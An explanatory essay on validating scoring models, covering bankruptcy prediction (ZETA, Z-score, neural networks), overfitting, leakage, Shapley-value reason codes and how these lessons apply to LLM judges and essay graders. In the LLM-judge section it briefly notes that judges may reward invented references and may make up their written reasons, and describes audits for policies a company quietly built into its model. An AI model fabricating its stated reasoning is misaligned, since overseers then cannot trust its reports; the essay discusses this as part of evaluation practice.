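| Accounts from | Failures: ZETA | Failures: Z-score | Survivors: ZETA | Survivors: Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
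| 1 year before | 96% | 87% | 90% | 82% |
| 2 years before | 85% | 83% | 93% | 89% |
| 3 years before | 75% | 71% | 91% | 91% |
| 4 years before | 68% | 62% | 90% | 86% |
| 5 years before | 70% | 56% | 82% | 86% |

The first row overstates ZETA's accuracy because the team had fitted its weights to those accounts. In the stricter check that set aside one firm at a time, ZETA identified 93% of failures. A lender could therefore see roughly what the secret formula added, a comparison that few buyers of AI evaluators get. ZETA was much more accurate one year and five years before failure, but identified hardly any more failures at two years.

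Rudin's stronger rule is more likely to exclude ZETA. ZETA is a weighted sum of seven measurements, so publishing the weights would produce a readable model with the same accuracy. The Z-score would not rule ZETA out, because it is less accurate. It is unclear whether an unpublished formula counts as an available alternative, and Rudin says only that the rule could "possibly" exclude credit scoring models. The ZETA case shows that the first answer can't rest on what lenders have always done. It needs Rudin's argument that the people a score affects are owed a model that someone can read.

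### Tested evidence, whatever the form

The second answer is that lenders need to know how often a model is wrong, and readable weights are only one thing that helps them find out. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out a procedure for this that doesn't require a readable formula. The Fed issued the guidance in April with the two other federal agencies that supervise banks. It is advisory and doesn't cover generative AI, so applying it to LLM judges extends it beyond its scope.

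Before testing a model, developers write down what it is for, because a good model can do harm when people use it for something else. They then test it, for instance on hold-out and out-of-time samples. Validation follows, normally before the bank first uses the model, and has three parts.

1. In a review of conceptual soundness, the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data, and asks whether the developers' tests support them. For a default model, a reviewer might ask why a ratio should have anything to do with failure.
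2. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the errors persistently exceed a limit that the bank has set, it may need to adjust the model or rebuild it.
3. In ongoing monitoring, the bank keeps checking whether the model still works as its products, customers and markets change.

The agencies also call for "effective challenge", which means criticism by people with the knowledge to find faults, the independence to report them, and the standing to get them fixed. How much checking a model needs depends on its purpose and how much business relies on it.

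This approach differs from Rudin's in two ways. When a model's theory is impractical to assess, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". An interpretability measure might estimate how strongly each input affects the output. When a bank buys a model, the agencies accept that the seller may withhold the code, the data or the method, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Under this approach, a bank could use ZETA without seeing its weights.

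A school district could follow the same steps with an essay grader whose code it can't see. Suppose the grader gives the same mark as experienced teachers on 700 of 1,000 new essays, and a formula that uses only the number of words matches the teachers on 680. The comparison doesn't prove that the grader is counting words, but it gives the district a good reason to test the grader on long, bad essays before using it.

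Some people want to use the existing tools on newer systems too. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. His argument is about banks, which already have examiners.

### Proposals for LLM judges

Two 2026 papers apply similar ideas directly to LLM judges. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), drawing on their experience of checking AI applications for financial institutions, argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that no bank should rely on benchmark scores alone to approve a system built on a language model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, but a working system also has to find the right documents, protect private data and pass difficult cases to a person. They want evidence in five areas: data, model design, performance, governance, and the surrounding software.

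Banks use LLM judges to assess such systems' answers. Payzun and colleagues think a judge should be "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth", and list the ways judges go wrong and a remedy for each. A judge may rate an answer higher because it comes first, so the tester should run each comparison in both orders. It may reward invented references, so someone should check facts separately from style. Averages can hide a rare but serious failure, so reports should include the worst cases. The tester should also record the prompts, fix the version of the judge, and compare its scores with human ratings.

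The paper recommends using several different judges and sending cases on which they disagree to an expert. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges with similar training may share the same blind spot. The paper also warns against taking a judge's written reasons at face value, since the judge can make them up. It is a position paper and offers no experiment showing how much these precautions reduce errors.

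Chehbouni and colleagues focus more on what people write down than on particular biases. Their five LLJ Cards contain 45 questions about the setting, the criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the results. Some questions are technical, such as which version of the model the judge uses, while others come before any technical choice, such as whether anyone should be measuring a given quality.

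Several questions on the trial-stage card would have been familiar to Altman. The card asks which models, prompts and settings the researchers tried, whether they reported the results, and why they stopped. Someone who tries 50 prompts and publishes the one that agrees best with human graders introduces the same search bias as someone who picks the best five ratios out of 22. The card also asks whether the test set includes hard cases, which the paper recommends adding to a random sample.

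A set of cards completed for one use would not carry over to another. Chehbouni and colleagues draw on measurement theory, in which validity depends on how a score is interpreted in a particular setting and is not a property of the test itself. A judge that works well on summaries of book reviews may be unsafe for summaries that doctors use, because an omission matters more there. Researchers often assume that earlier studies have already validated a judge, but Chehbouni and colleagues urge them to check it again in each new setting. They developed the cards around summarisation, safety training and data labelling, and warn that the cards may fit other uses less well.

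### What tests can miss

Test data can have the same faults as the data used to build the model. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, a label for the type of equipment. If sicker patients at a hospital are more likely to get a portable X-ray, the word helps to predict disease there. New images from that hospital would also carry the word, so a network that relied on it could do well on a hold-out sample and then fail elsewhere. With a readable model, anyone could see that it used the word.

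Defenders of testing can answer that a hold-out sample is only one part of the bank regulators' procedure. A review of the design might reveal the clue, and a test at another hospital probably would. Reading a model can also miss problems, since the Z-score's formula gave no sign that X2 would stop working for technology companies.

The reply works better for the people who choose an evaluator than for the people it evaluates. A school that knows an essay grader has an error rate of 5% can judge how far to trust it, but a pupil still can't tell from that rate whether her own essay was graded wrongly.

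### Why the comparison with lending may fail

The first two answers depend on being able to count an evaluator's mistakes. The third casts doubt on this by comparing evaluators with lenders, who have three advantages: borrowers visibly repay or default, the question stays much the same from year to year, and bank supervisors can ask to see the evidence. Most evaluators lack at least one of these advantages, and many lack all three.

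The missing outcome is the most serious difference, because a default model predicts an event, whereas an essay grade doesn't predict anything in particular. Chehbouni and colleagues separate the concept people want to measure from the criteria they use and the resulting scores. In lending, the concept and the recorded event are nearly the same. For a summary, somebody first has to decide what makes it good, and the criteria can conflict, since a summary with more information may be less coherent. Two schools that chose different criteria could calculate different error rates for the same grader without either making a mistake.

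An LLM judge's task is also less stable than a lender's. The same judge may assess summaries and then computer code. Payzun and colleagues warn that replacing the underlying model can undo an earlier validation even when the new model scores better on benchmarks, because it may behave differently in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

If there is no agreed right answer, an evaluator can instead compare a system with others of its kind. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) use this approach in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* to look for policies that a company has built into its model without announcing them, such as avoiding topics that embarrass a government. There is no neutral standard for how a model should discuss such topics, so they put the same questions to the company's model and to models from other companies, and measure how far its answers differ from theirs.

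They do this in two ways. In one, a separate program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together. The auditors then calculate the average distance between the audited model's answers and the others. In the second, an LLM judge scores every answer on a scale that runs from factual to openly censored. If sᵢ is the audited model's score on question i, and mᵢ is the median of the other models' scores, then

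dᵢ = sᵢ − mᵢ, and D = the median of all the dᵢ.

They use medians because the steps on such a scale may not be equal in size. To check that a result isn't due to the choice of questions, they draw 20,000 new samples from the questions and recalculate D for each. They also exclude judge models from the comparison group, since a judge may favour its own answers. In one audit, they put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to eight systems, including two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

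Arbabi and Kerschbaum do not discuss essay grading, but their calculation would work for it. Suppose a grader gives five essays the marks 3, 4, 2, 5 and 3, and the median marks from several other graders are 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4. The differences are −1, 0, −1, 0 and −1, so D is −1. The grader tends to be a point harsher than the others. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the other graders all give extra credit for length, the harsher grader may be the only one marking properly. Arbabi and Kerschbaum are clear that their method measures only relative deviation, and they do not assume that the comparison models are correct or unbiased.

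One objection is that lending isn't so tidy either. Of the 53 "bankrupt" firms behind ZETA, five had not filed for bankruptcy. The team counted them as failures because they had been propped up by the government, forced to merge, or taken over by their banks. The task may not be stable either, given what happened to X2. Altman also published his error rates as an academic, without waiting for a bank supervisor to ask for them. If bankruptcy researchers could work with blurred outcomes and changing conditions, perhaps people who study evaluators can too.

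That is a fair reason not to treat the difference as absolute, but in lending the doubt is mostly about borderline cases. A researcher who disagreed about the five firms could drop them and still have 48 clear failures. With essays and summaries, the disagreement can affect the whole sample. Dropping a few disputed summaries would not have reconciled the experts and the crowdworkers in Narayanan's study. The third answer is weaker for evaluators whose judgments can be checked against results. An employer can see how the people it hired turned out, and a programmer can run the code that an LLM judge has approved.

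### Five points of dispute

The three answers part on five points.

1. People who want readable models tend to trust simple formulas more on new cases, while people who rely on tests expect a good hold-out sample to expose overfitting in a model of any kind.
2. On Rudin's view only a readable model can give its true reasons, whereas the second answer allows users to probe an opaque model from outside, and to rely on its record where that fails.
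3. Testing requires some agreement about what counts as a mistake, and the third answer denies that most evaluators have enough of it.
4. Any test result can go out of date when the model or the people it scores change, and it is disputed whether monitoring can catch this for evaluators as it can for loans.
5. Banks have supervisors who can ask for evidence, and the answers differ on how much the demand is worth where nobody has the power to enforce it.

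## Do black-box default models overfit more than simple ones?

A neural network can fit curves and interactions between financial ratios that a weighted sum cannot. This flexibility helps when those patterns are real, but it also lets the network fit more of the noise in its sample. Bankruptcy researchers have compared the two kinds of model since about 1990, and their results still conflict.

*Corporate Distress Diagnosis* (Altman, Marco and Varetto, 1994) is an early comparison of discriminant functions and neural networks, using data on more than 1,000 healthy, vulnerable and unsound Italian firms from 1982–1992. Both methods classified over 90% of the hold-out firms correctly, but the researchers warned that overfitting in training and "illogical weightings" of the indicators reduced the accuracy of black-box networks. They called for more tests and suggested using the two methods together.

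Combining the two models helps only if they make mistakes about different firms. Suppose each model is right about 90% of firms. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18 firms in 100, which an analyst can then examine, and both will be wrong on only one. If they make the same mistakes, they will never disagree, and the second model adds nothing.

### Illogical weightings

A weighting is illogical if it moves the score in a direction that makes no economic sense, such as rating a firm as safer because it has more debt. In a weighted sum, a reader can check for this from the signs of the weights. None of the Z-score's five weights is illogical, because all are positive and a lender would expect each of the five ratios to be higher in a sound firm.

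A simple model can give a ratio the opposite sign to the one a lender would expect. In *Adapting Altman's Bankruptcy Prediction Model to the Compositional Data Methodology*, Keivani, Coenders and Escaramís (2026) fitted a logit to the accounts of Spanish wholesalers. The weight on current assets divided by current liabilities is +2.61. If a firm's current assets rise from 1.0 to 1.1 times its current liabilities and nothing else changes, the model's predicted odds of bankruptcy go up by 30%. A lender would expect them to fall, because the firm has more to pay its bills with.

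Keivani and colleagues point to two problems with this model. Its ten ratios overlap so much that one often can't change while the others stay the same, and a few firms have such extreme ratios that some predicted probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. They then built a second logit from the logarithms of six ratios that don't overlap. Its two statistically significant weights have the signs a lender would expect. Higher sales relative to current assets and higher retained earnings relative to long-term debt both lower the odds of bankruptcy.

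A surprising sign shows where to start questioning a model, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong. The negative weight on X2 in Oberhößel's recalculated Z-score also looked illogical, but it reflected a real change in which companies were on the stock market.

A network offers no such sign to check. In a simple network, several weighted sums of the ratios each pass through an S-shaped curve, s, and the network then adds up the results:

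score = v₁·s(a₁) + v₂·s(a₂) + …

Here a₁ and a₂ are the weighted sums, and v₁ and v₂ are the weights on the results. If debt has the weight w₁ in the first sum and w₂ in the second, a small rise in debt changes the score at the rate

v₁·w₁·s′(a₁) + v₂·w₂·s′(a₂) + …,

where s′ is the slope of the curve at the point where the firm happens to be. Suppose v₁·w₁ is +8 and v₂·w₂ is −8. For a firm where the two slopes are 0.2 and 0.1, the rate is +0.8, so more debt raises the predicted risk. For a firm where they are 0.1 and 0.2, the rate is −0.8, so more debt lowers it.

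Overfitting can cause this kind of reversal. If a few heavily indebted firms in the sample survived because their owners rescued them, a formula with one weight on debt still has to fit that weight to all the firms. A neural network can fit those few firms separately and rate similar firms as safe.

Some common summaries of a network would not reveal the problem. *Predicting bankruptcy using neural networks and other classification methods* (du Jardin, 2010) uses one that averages the size of each ratio's effect over all firms and ignores its direction. Such a summary could show that debt strongly affects a network's predictions without showing whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk of bankruptcy.

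### A network that did badly on new loans

Matoussi and Abdelmoula (2008) report a large gap between training and testing performance in *Using A Neural Network-Based Methodology for Credit–Risk Evaluation of A Tunisian Bank*. They trained networks on 800 of 1,100 loan files from 2002 and 2003 to predict which firms would pay more than three months late, then tested the networks on the other 300 files, all from 2003.

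They also varied the networks' size and inputs. A network with no hidden layer is essentially a logit, and each hidden layer adds another round of weighted sums and curves. The table shows some of the results, with an asterisk marking the networks the paper highlights.

| Information used | Hidden layers | Correct in training | Correct on the 300 test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios without cash flow | None | 79.6% | 79.3% |
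| Ratios without cash flow | Three* | 97.1% | 71.0% |
| Cash-flow ratios added | None | 85.6% | 50.3% |
| Cash-flow ratios added | Two* | 97.3% | 90.0% |
| Cash-flow ratios added | Three | 98.3% | 67.3% |
| Collateral, loan size and industry also added | None | 88.4% | 71.3% |
| Collateral, loan size and industry also added | Two* | 99.5% | 95.3% |

The first highlighted network's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 71%, which looks like overfitting. It had 602 adjustable numbers and only 800 files to learn from. It also did worse than assuming that every firm would pay on time. About 80% of the 2003 files belonged to firms that did, so this assumption would probably have been right for about 80% of the test files.

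The network with no hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy in training and testing, but at 79.3% it did no better than the rule. Stable accuracy is a weak reason to choose a model if it has learned little.

With better information, the gap between training and test accuracy for the highlighted networks shrank from 26 points to 7 and then to 4. The cash-flow result is less impressive than it looks, because the 90% network was the best of seven on the test files. The one with the highest training accuracy scored 67.3% on those files, so an analyst who had chosen by training accuracy would have seen no improvement in the gap. Choosing by test results uses the test files to build the model, so a fair measure of its accuracy needs a third set of files. The 95.3% result is a little more convincing, because that network also had the best training result in its group.

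The model without a hidden layer was no more reliable. When it received the cash-flow ratios, its accuracy on the test files fell to 50.3%. It had about 50 adjustable numbers and 800 files, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the 35-point drop. The paper also reports a mean squared error of 0.3% on the test files for the network that misclassified 29% of them. A misclassified file would normally add at least 0.25 to the sum before averaging, so the error should have been at least 7%. The study illustrates well how a network can fail on new cases, but its figures are too uneven to show how often this happens.

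### Studies in which flexible models win

Other researchers have found that flexible models do better than simple ones on firms outside their training data. In *Machine learning models and bankruptcy prediction*, Barboza, Kimura and Altman (2017) tried to predict bankruptcy a year ahead for North American firms. Their best model was a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Each tree overfits, but the trees tend to overfit to different quirks of the data, so the vote cancels out part of the error.

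The random forest classified 87% of the test sample correctly, against 69% for a logit and 50% for discriminant analysis. These models used Altman's five ratios and six other measurements, such as growth in sales and in the number of employees. All the models, both simple and flexible, predicted better with the extra measurements.

*Predicting Corporate Bankruptcy* (Jones, Johnstone and Wilson, 2017) compared 16 methods on a large sample of American bankruptcies. Random forests and boosting did significantly better than the rest on both a cross-sectional and a longitudinal test sample. Boosting also combines many trees, but it builds them in sequence so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Logit and discriminant analysis still did reasonably well, a much better result for discriminant analysis than the 50% that Barboza and colleagues found.

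The next table shows four studies that give figures for both kinds of model. The studies use different measures, so figures are comparable only within a row. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

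| Study | Sample and test | Measure | Logit | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| du Jardin | 1,020 small French retailers, half of which failed; tested on 520 of them, with accounts from a later year | Firms classified correctly | 90.8% | 93.8% (network) |
| Barboza and colleagues | More than 10,000 yearly records of North American firms, 1985–2013; tested on a separate sample | Firms classified correctly | 69% | 87% (random forest) |
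| Keivani and colleagues | 31,131 Spanish wholesalers, 97 of which failed; tested on a random 30%, with 28 failures | Average of failures caught and survivors cleared | 76% | 77% (random forest) |
| Alcarva | 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, about 3,040 of which defaulted | AUC | 0.734 | 0.792 (network) |

The flexible model does better in every row, by between 1 and 18 points. Braunsberger and Aschauer reviewed the wider literature and concluded that machine learning is more accurate overall, although the logit performs about as well as the simpler machine learning models. In *A Race for Long Horizon Bankruptcy Prediction*, Altman, Iwanicz-Drozdowska and colleagues (2020) compared five methods on small and medium-sized European firms, up to ten years before bankruptcy. The logit and neural networks beat the other three.

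This evidence doesn't show that flexible models avoid overfitting, but a model can overfit badly and still be the better choice. Suppose a random forest scores 99% in training and 87% on new firms, while a logit scores 70% and 69%. The forest has overfitted more, but it correctly classifies 18 more new firms in every 100. A lender should choose between models by their accuracy on new firms. The gap between training and new-firm accuracy is useful mainly as a warning that the training score is an unreliable forecast.

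Simple models can also fail for reasons other than overfitting. For example, a few firms with extreme ratios can distort Fisher's weights. Removing every firm with an outlying ratio would have cut the Spanish sample by 31%. Outliers affect a decision tree less because it uses only whether a ratio is above or below some value, not by how much.

### Why the results differ

The main difficulty is that few firms fail. In the Spanish test, the better logit caught 24 of the 28 failures (86%) and the better random forest caught 25 (89%), a difference of one firm. But the forest also wrongly flagged nearly 200 more survivors. When Keivani and colleagues repeated the comparison on different parts of the training data, both models usually caught between 64% and 93% of failures. The logit could easily come out ahead in another study with 28 failures.

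Older studies often had even less data. Falavigna (2006), in *Models for Default Risk Analysis*, describes one that trained networks on 57 firms, tested them on 30, and concluded that bankruptcy prediction doesn't need a complex network. With 30 test firms, misclassifying one more firm lowers the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

Which method is most accurate can also depend on the choice of ratios. Du Jardin started from 41 ratios and gave each method a set chosen to suit it. On the test firms, the network got 488 of 520 right, the logit 472 and discriminant analysis 443. In an earlier check on firms from the first year, he also gave all three methods the set chosen for discriminant analysis, which then scored 87.2%, while the other two did slightly worse. With ratios chosen for the network, the network scored 94%, the logit 90% and discriminant analysis 84%. A researcher who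 took the ratios from an older study, as many do, might conclude that the network had no advantage.

#### Random and out-of-time splits

Keivani and colleagues split their firms at random, so the test firms came from the same industry and year as the training firms.

Suppose a shortage of parts during one recession ruins firms that hold little inventory. A flexible model may learn that low inventory is dangerous. A random split puts firms from that recession into both the training and test samples, so the pattern holds in the test but would fail in a later sample. A simple model can make the same mistake if one of its ratios includes inventory. A flexible model has more ways to make it, because it can also pick up temporary combinations of ratios.

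du Jardin's test was out of time, but only by a year. He used accounts from 2002 to build the models and accounts of different firms from 2003 to test them. The network lost almost nothing between its best validation result and its best result on the later firms, going from 94.0% to 93.8%. The logit fell from 92.0% to 90.8% and discriminant analysis from 87.2% to 85.2%. The most flexible model was therefore the most stable, the opposite of what happened in Tunisia.

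#### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model or its test uses information that a lender wouldn't have had when deciding. It makes results look better than they are, and it tends to inflate the results of flexible models more because they can exploit weaker patterns.

The Tunisian study probably has some leakage. Its 1,100 files came from 550 firms, one per firm per year, and the training set included all the files from 2002. The 300 test files from 2003 therefore appear to belong to firms already in the training set. A firm's accounts and payment habits often change little in a year, so a network could do well by matching a file to the same firm's earlier one. A bank would want to know how well the network performs on firms the bank has never lent to. A fair comparison would put both of a firm's files in the training set or both in the test set.

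The selection of firms can leak information too. The failures in the sample du Jardin used to build his models dated from 2003, but the healthy firms he chose were in very good shape and still in business in 2005. A lender reading the accounts in 2003 couldn't have excluded the firms that were about to get into trouble in 2004, and excluding these borderline cases makes the two groups easier to tell apart. He took more care over dates when choosing the bankrupt firms. They had to have failed at least 16 months after publishing their accounts, so that managers' attempts to disguise the problem would not distort the figures.

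#### Rebalanced samples

A model trained on 69 failures and 21,722 survivors can classify 99.7% of those firms correctly by predicting that none will fail. To avoid this, Keivani and colleagues trained their models on all 69 failures and only 69 of the survivors. They left the test sample as it was, so its results reflect how rare failure is. But the training sample shrank to 138 firms, and flexible models usually need more data than simple ones, which may partly explain why the forest and the logit nearly tied.

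Other researchers copy the failures instead of discarding survivors. This is safe if they first split the data into training and test samples. If they copy each failure ten times and then split at random, almost every failure in the test sample will also have a copy in the training sample. A flexible model can then match the copies, which will look like excellent prediction.

Rebalancing also distorts probabilities, which may explain the logit's high Brier score of 0.162 in Alcarva's study. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. A lender who gave every applicant a 15.2% chance of default, the rate in the whole sample, would score 0.152 × 0.848, or about 0.129. The logit ranked applicants much better than chance, but its probabilities seem to have been less accurate than using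 the sample's default rate for everyone. Training on a rebalanced sample would produce this pattern, because the model would overestimate most applicants' risk.

### How researchers limit overfitting

Regularisation penalises a model for being complicated while it is learning. In a common version, weight decay, the computer looks for the weights that minimise

error on the training sample + λ × (sum of the squared weights).

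This penalty works like Rudin's penalty for extra rules, but applies to large weights. A network needs large weights to make an exception for a single firm, because they let a tiny change in a ratio swing the prediction. The penalty therefore discourages such exceptions.

If λ is too large, the network ignores real patterns as well, so analysts often choose λ by cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they divide the sample into ten parts, train the network on nine and test it on the tenth. They do this ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and average the errors. They then repeat this with other values of λ and keep the value with the lowest average error.

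du Jardin chose four settings in this way, including the weight decay and the number of weighted sums in the hidden layer. The ranges he gives allow 900 combinations, and he checked them on 50 different sets of ratios, which kept 30 computers busy for about five days. He also trained many versions of each model on random resamples and let them vote. These precautions probably explain much of the difference between his network and the Tunisian one. They also made the logit harder to read, since its result came from a vote among many sets of weights.

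Cross-validation doesn't remove search bias, since the best of 900 combinations will have done well partly by luck. But du Jardin could report a fair figure because he had kept the 520 later firms out of the search.

Readable models need these precautions too. Braunsberger and Aschauer note that hazard models can overfit as researchers add more predictors, even though anyone can read their weights. The risk depends on how much freedom the model and the analyst have relative to the number of failures in the sample.

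### Overfitting in a model that nobody trained locally

The Texas essay engine learns from answers that people have scored, so it can overfit in the same way as a default model. A school that uses a commercial language model as a judge can also overfit. Writing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but the school can choose a prompt that works well only on the essays it used to test it.

Suppose a teacher marks 40 essays and uses them to test 50 prompts for an AI grader, each of which would agree with her on 75% of essays in the long run. If the prompts make their errors independently, the best one will typically agree with her on 36 of the 40, or 90%. With 400 marked essays, the best would typically reach about 80%. Real prompts tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the best score would exaggerate the prompt's accuracy by less.

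A school can overfit a rubric in the same way. If three of the best essays in the sample happen to mention a local bridge, the teacher may find that adding a point for "uses a local example" brings the judge's marks closer to hers. That item may not help the next year, when the essays are about volcanoes. Because the criteria are readable, a colleague may well question the item, as a lender would question a wrong sign.

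As du Jardin did with his later firms, the school should keep some marked essays out of the search and test the winning prompt or rubric on them once. If it changes the prompt after seeing the result, it needs new essays for the next test.

#### Test items in the training data

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include the items in a test. Researchers call this contamination. For example, an essay that a school never showed to the model may have been online for years with its official mark.

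Suppose a school tests an AI judge on 200 essays, 60 of which were in its training data with their marks. The judge gives the official mark to 57 of those 60 but to only 98 of the other 140. It scores 155 out of 200, or 77.5%, but will get only about 70% of new essays right. Like the rule in the earlier example that matched each firm to itself, it looks accurate partly because it was tested on cases from its training data.

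Contamination is harder to rule out than ordinary overfitting. Altman knew which 66 firms he had used to set the weights, so he could test the model on 25 others. A school usually can't find out what a commercial model was trained on, and even a complete list might be too long to search for every reworded copy of a test essay. The school can avoid most of the problem by testing the judge on essays its pupils have just written and nobody has published. A much lower score on these than on old, published essays would suggest contamination, though the new essays might also be harder to mark. Having two teachers mark both sets independently would help distinguish the two explanations, because the teachers should disagree more often on harder essays.

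A language model that predicts bankruptcy would raise the same problem. If a researcher shows it the 2007 accounts of Lehman Brothers and asks whether the bank is in danger, a correct answer means little, because the model's training data almost certainly included reports of the bank's collapse in 2008. Removing the name may not be enough if the figures are distinctive. A test on firms whose outcomes became known only after the model's training ended would be much more convincing, but the researcher would have to wait for some of them to fail.

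### Readable models or good tests?

On this evidence, overfitting alone is a weak reason to insist on a readable model. Flexible models have often done better than simple ones on unseen firms, including firms from later years, and simple models have sometimes done badly. A hold-out sample can reveal overfitting in either kind of model.

The studies are a less direct test of Rudin's view that a readable model can usually match a black box. Most of them compare new black boxes with the logit or discriminant analysis, which bankruptcy researchers were already using by 1980. Rudin means readable models found by computer search, such as the three-rule list for predicting arrest. On Barboza and colleagues' data, a random forest beat an ordinary logit by 18 points, but another readable model might have come closer.

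Rudin's rule requires two models to perform "equally well", and it isn't obvious when they do. The Spanish logit and random forest probably do, given how few failures there were. In Alcarva's study, the network ranked applicants better than the logit but treated a disadvantaged group worse. The ratio of that group's approval rate to other applicants' was 0.67 with the logit and 0.58 with the network. After an adjustment to make the network fairer, its AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.765 and the ratio rose to 0.84, both still better than the unadjusted logit's. A lender who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to make that adjustment.

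The Tunisian networks were also tested on a hold-out sample, but the test files probably came from firms already in the training data, and the network with 90% accuracy was the best of seven on those same files. Neither problem is visible in the accuracy figure. A buyer who gives up the right to read a model's weights therefore needs to know more about its test, including where the cases came from, how many failures or wrong grades it contained, and how many versions the developer tried before reporting one.

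## Can an opaque model's reasons be checked?

A hold-out test shows how often a model is wrong, but it doesn't show why a refused borrower got a low score. American lenders still have to give her reasons. They can calculate the reasons from a simple model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation. For an opaque model, they need a tool that estimates the reasons from outside the model, and someone then has to check the tool's estimates.

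### Reason codes

A scorecard predicts default by awarding points for each factor in an application and adding them up. To find the reason codes, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a reference value, such as the maximum available or the average among approved applicants, and reports the largest shortfalls. In an invented example, the applicant needs 150 points and has 80.

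| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Shortfall from maximum | Average, approved applicants | Shortfall from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment in the past two years | 40 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| 85% of her credit limit in use | 25 | 70 | 45 | 45 | 20 |
| Two years of credit history | 15 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| **Total** | **80** | **235** | **155** | **165** | **85** |

Her main problem is a short credit history if the lender compares her with the maximum, which represents a perfect applicant, but it is the missed payment if the lender uses the average, which represents the people who usually get loans. Both answers are correct, so the lender should choose the reference before seeing the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever reason it preferred.

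The applicant doesn't see this table. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), a notice of refusal based on a credit score must generally list up to four key factors that lowered the score. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* adds that the lender must name factors it actually considered, but need not explain how or why they counted. Full marks for credit history would bring her to only 140 points, but if her notice named only that factor, she might think that waiting a few years would be enough.

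### Shapley values

Reason codes are easy to compute when each factor has its own points. In a random forest or a neural network, the effect of debt may depend on income, so debt has no fixed number of points to compare with a reference. Shapley values get around this by using a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the players of a game.

The calculation starts from a reference applicant and switches one factor at a time to the real applicant's value, recording how much the model's output changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order of the switches, so a factor's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders.

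Suppose a model gives the reference applicant a 4% risk of default. The risk rises to 10% with the real applicant's high debt, 6% with her irregular income, and 24% with both. If debt is added first, it adds 6 points and income then adds 14. If income is added first, it adds 2 points and debt then adds 18. The Shapley value of each factor is its average over the two orders, which is (6 + 18) / 2 = 12 points for debt and (14 + 2) / 2 = 8 points for income. Together they account for the 20-point difference between the two applicants.

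For n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of factors that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With two factors, S is either empty or contains the other factor, and each case has a weight of ½, as in the example.

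In a scorecard the order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are the shortfalls in the table. In a more complex model they are harder to interpret, because how much a factor contributed to the applicant's risk can differ from how much the risk would fall if she changed that factor. If the applicant in the example got rid of her high debt, her risk would fall by 18 points, from 24% to 6%. The Shapley value for her debt is only 12 points, because Shapley values divide the joint effect of debt and income between the two factors.

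Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical. *Understanding Financial Distress* (Koodoruth, 2025) used Shapley values to find which financial figures drove several models' bankruptcy predictions. Some of the models used five ratios, much like Altman's, from each of 20 quarters, which makes 100 inputs and more than 10³⁰ possible sets of them. Software therefore has to estimate the average or use shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. Many of the sets also describe firms that could hardly exist, such as one whose accumulated profits vanish for a single quarter and then return. The training data contains no such firms, but the model's predictions for them still affect the result.

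### Do explanation tools agree?

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a large study published by the research organisation FinRegLab, tested tools for explaining credit models. It compared tools from seven companies and some free ones on the same set of models, which ranged from a logit to a neural network that used hundreds of details from credit reports.

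Nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's output, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. Each tool listed features as the reasons for an applicant's refusal. The researchers improved those features and checked whether the predicted risk fell more than when they improved random features or features closely correlated with the listed ones. They also checked whether other applicants with similar credit characteristics were likely to be refused.

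Some tools did well on both tests. Others did no better than picking features at random, so an applicant would learn almost nothing from a notice based on them. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for the complex models. Rudin's objection that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong therefore applies to some tools much more than to others. A lender can't tell which kind it has without running tests like these.

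The good tools mostly agreed with one another, while the poor ones were more likely to give inconsistent answers. On complex models, even good tools sometimes named different features, but most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped related features. For example, one tool might attribute a refusal to mortgage payments 30 days late and another to payments 90 days late. A refused applicant could be told "late mortgage payments", which covers both, but an auditor looking for a faulty column in the data would need to know which it was.

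The researchers could only compare tools with each other and with simple benchmarks, so the study doesn't show that any tool found the true causes. The company that supplied the data also hid some feature names, so they couldn't test how well lenders turn a tool's output into the reasons printed on a notice.

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, ran a similar test on text. Their models read transcripts of mathematics lessons and rated the teacher's feedback to pupils from 1 to 7. Some were language models trained on expert ratings, and others were general-purpose LLMs given a prompt. For the trained models, the researchers calculated a Shapley value for each sentence. They asked the LLMs to list the ten most influential sentences. They then deleted the chosen sentences one by one and had the model score the transcript again.

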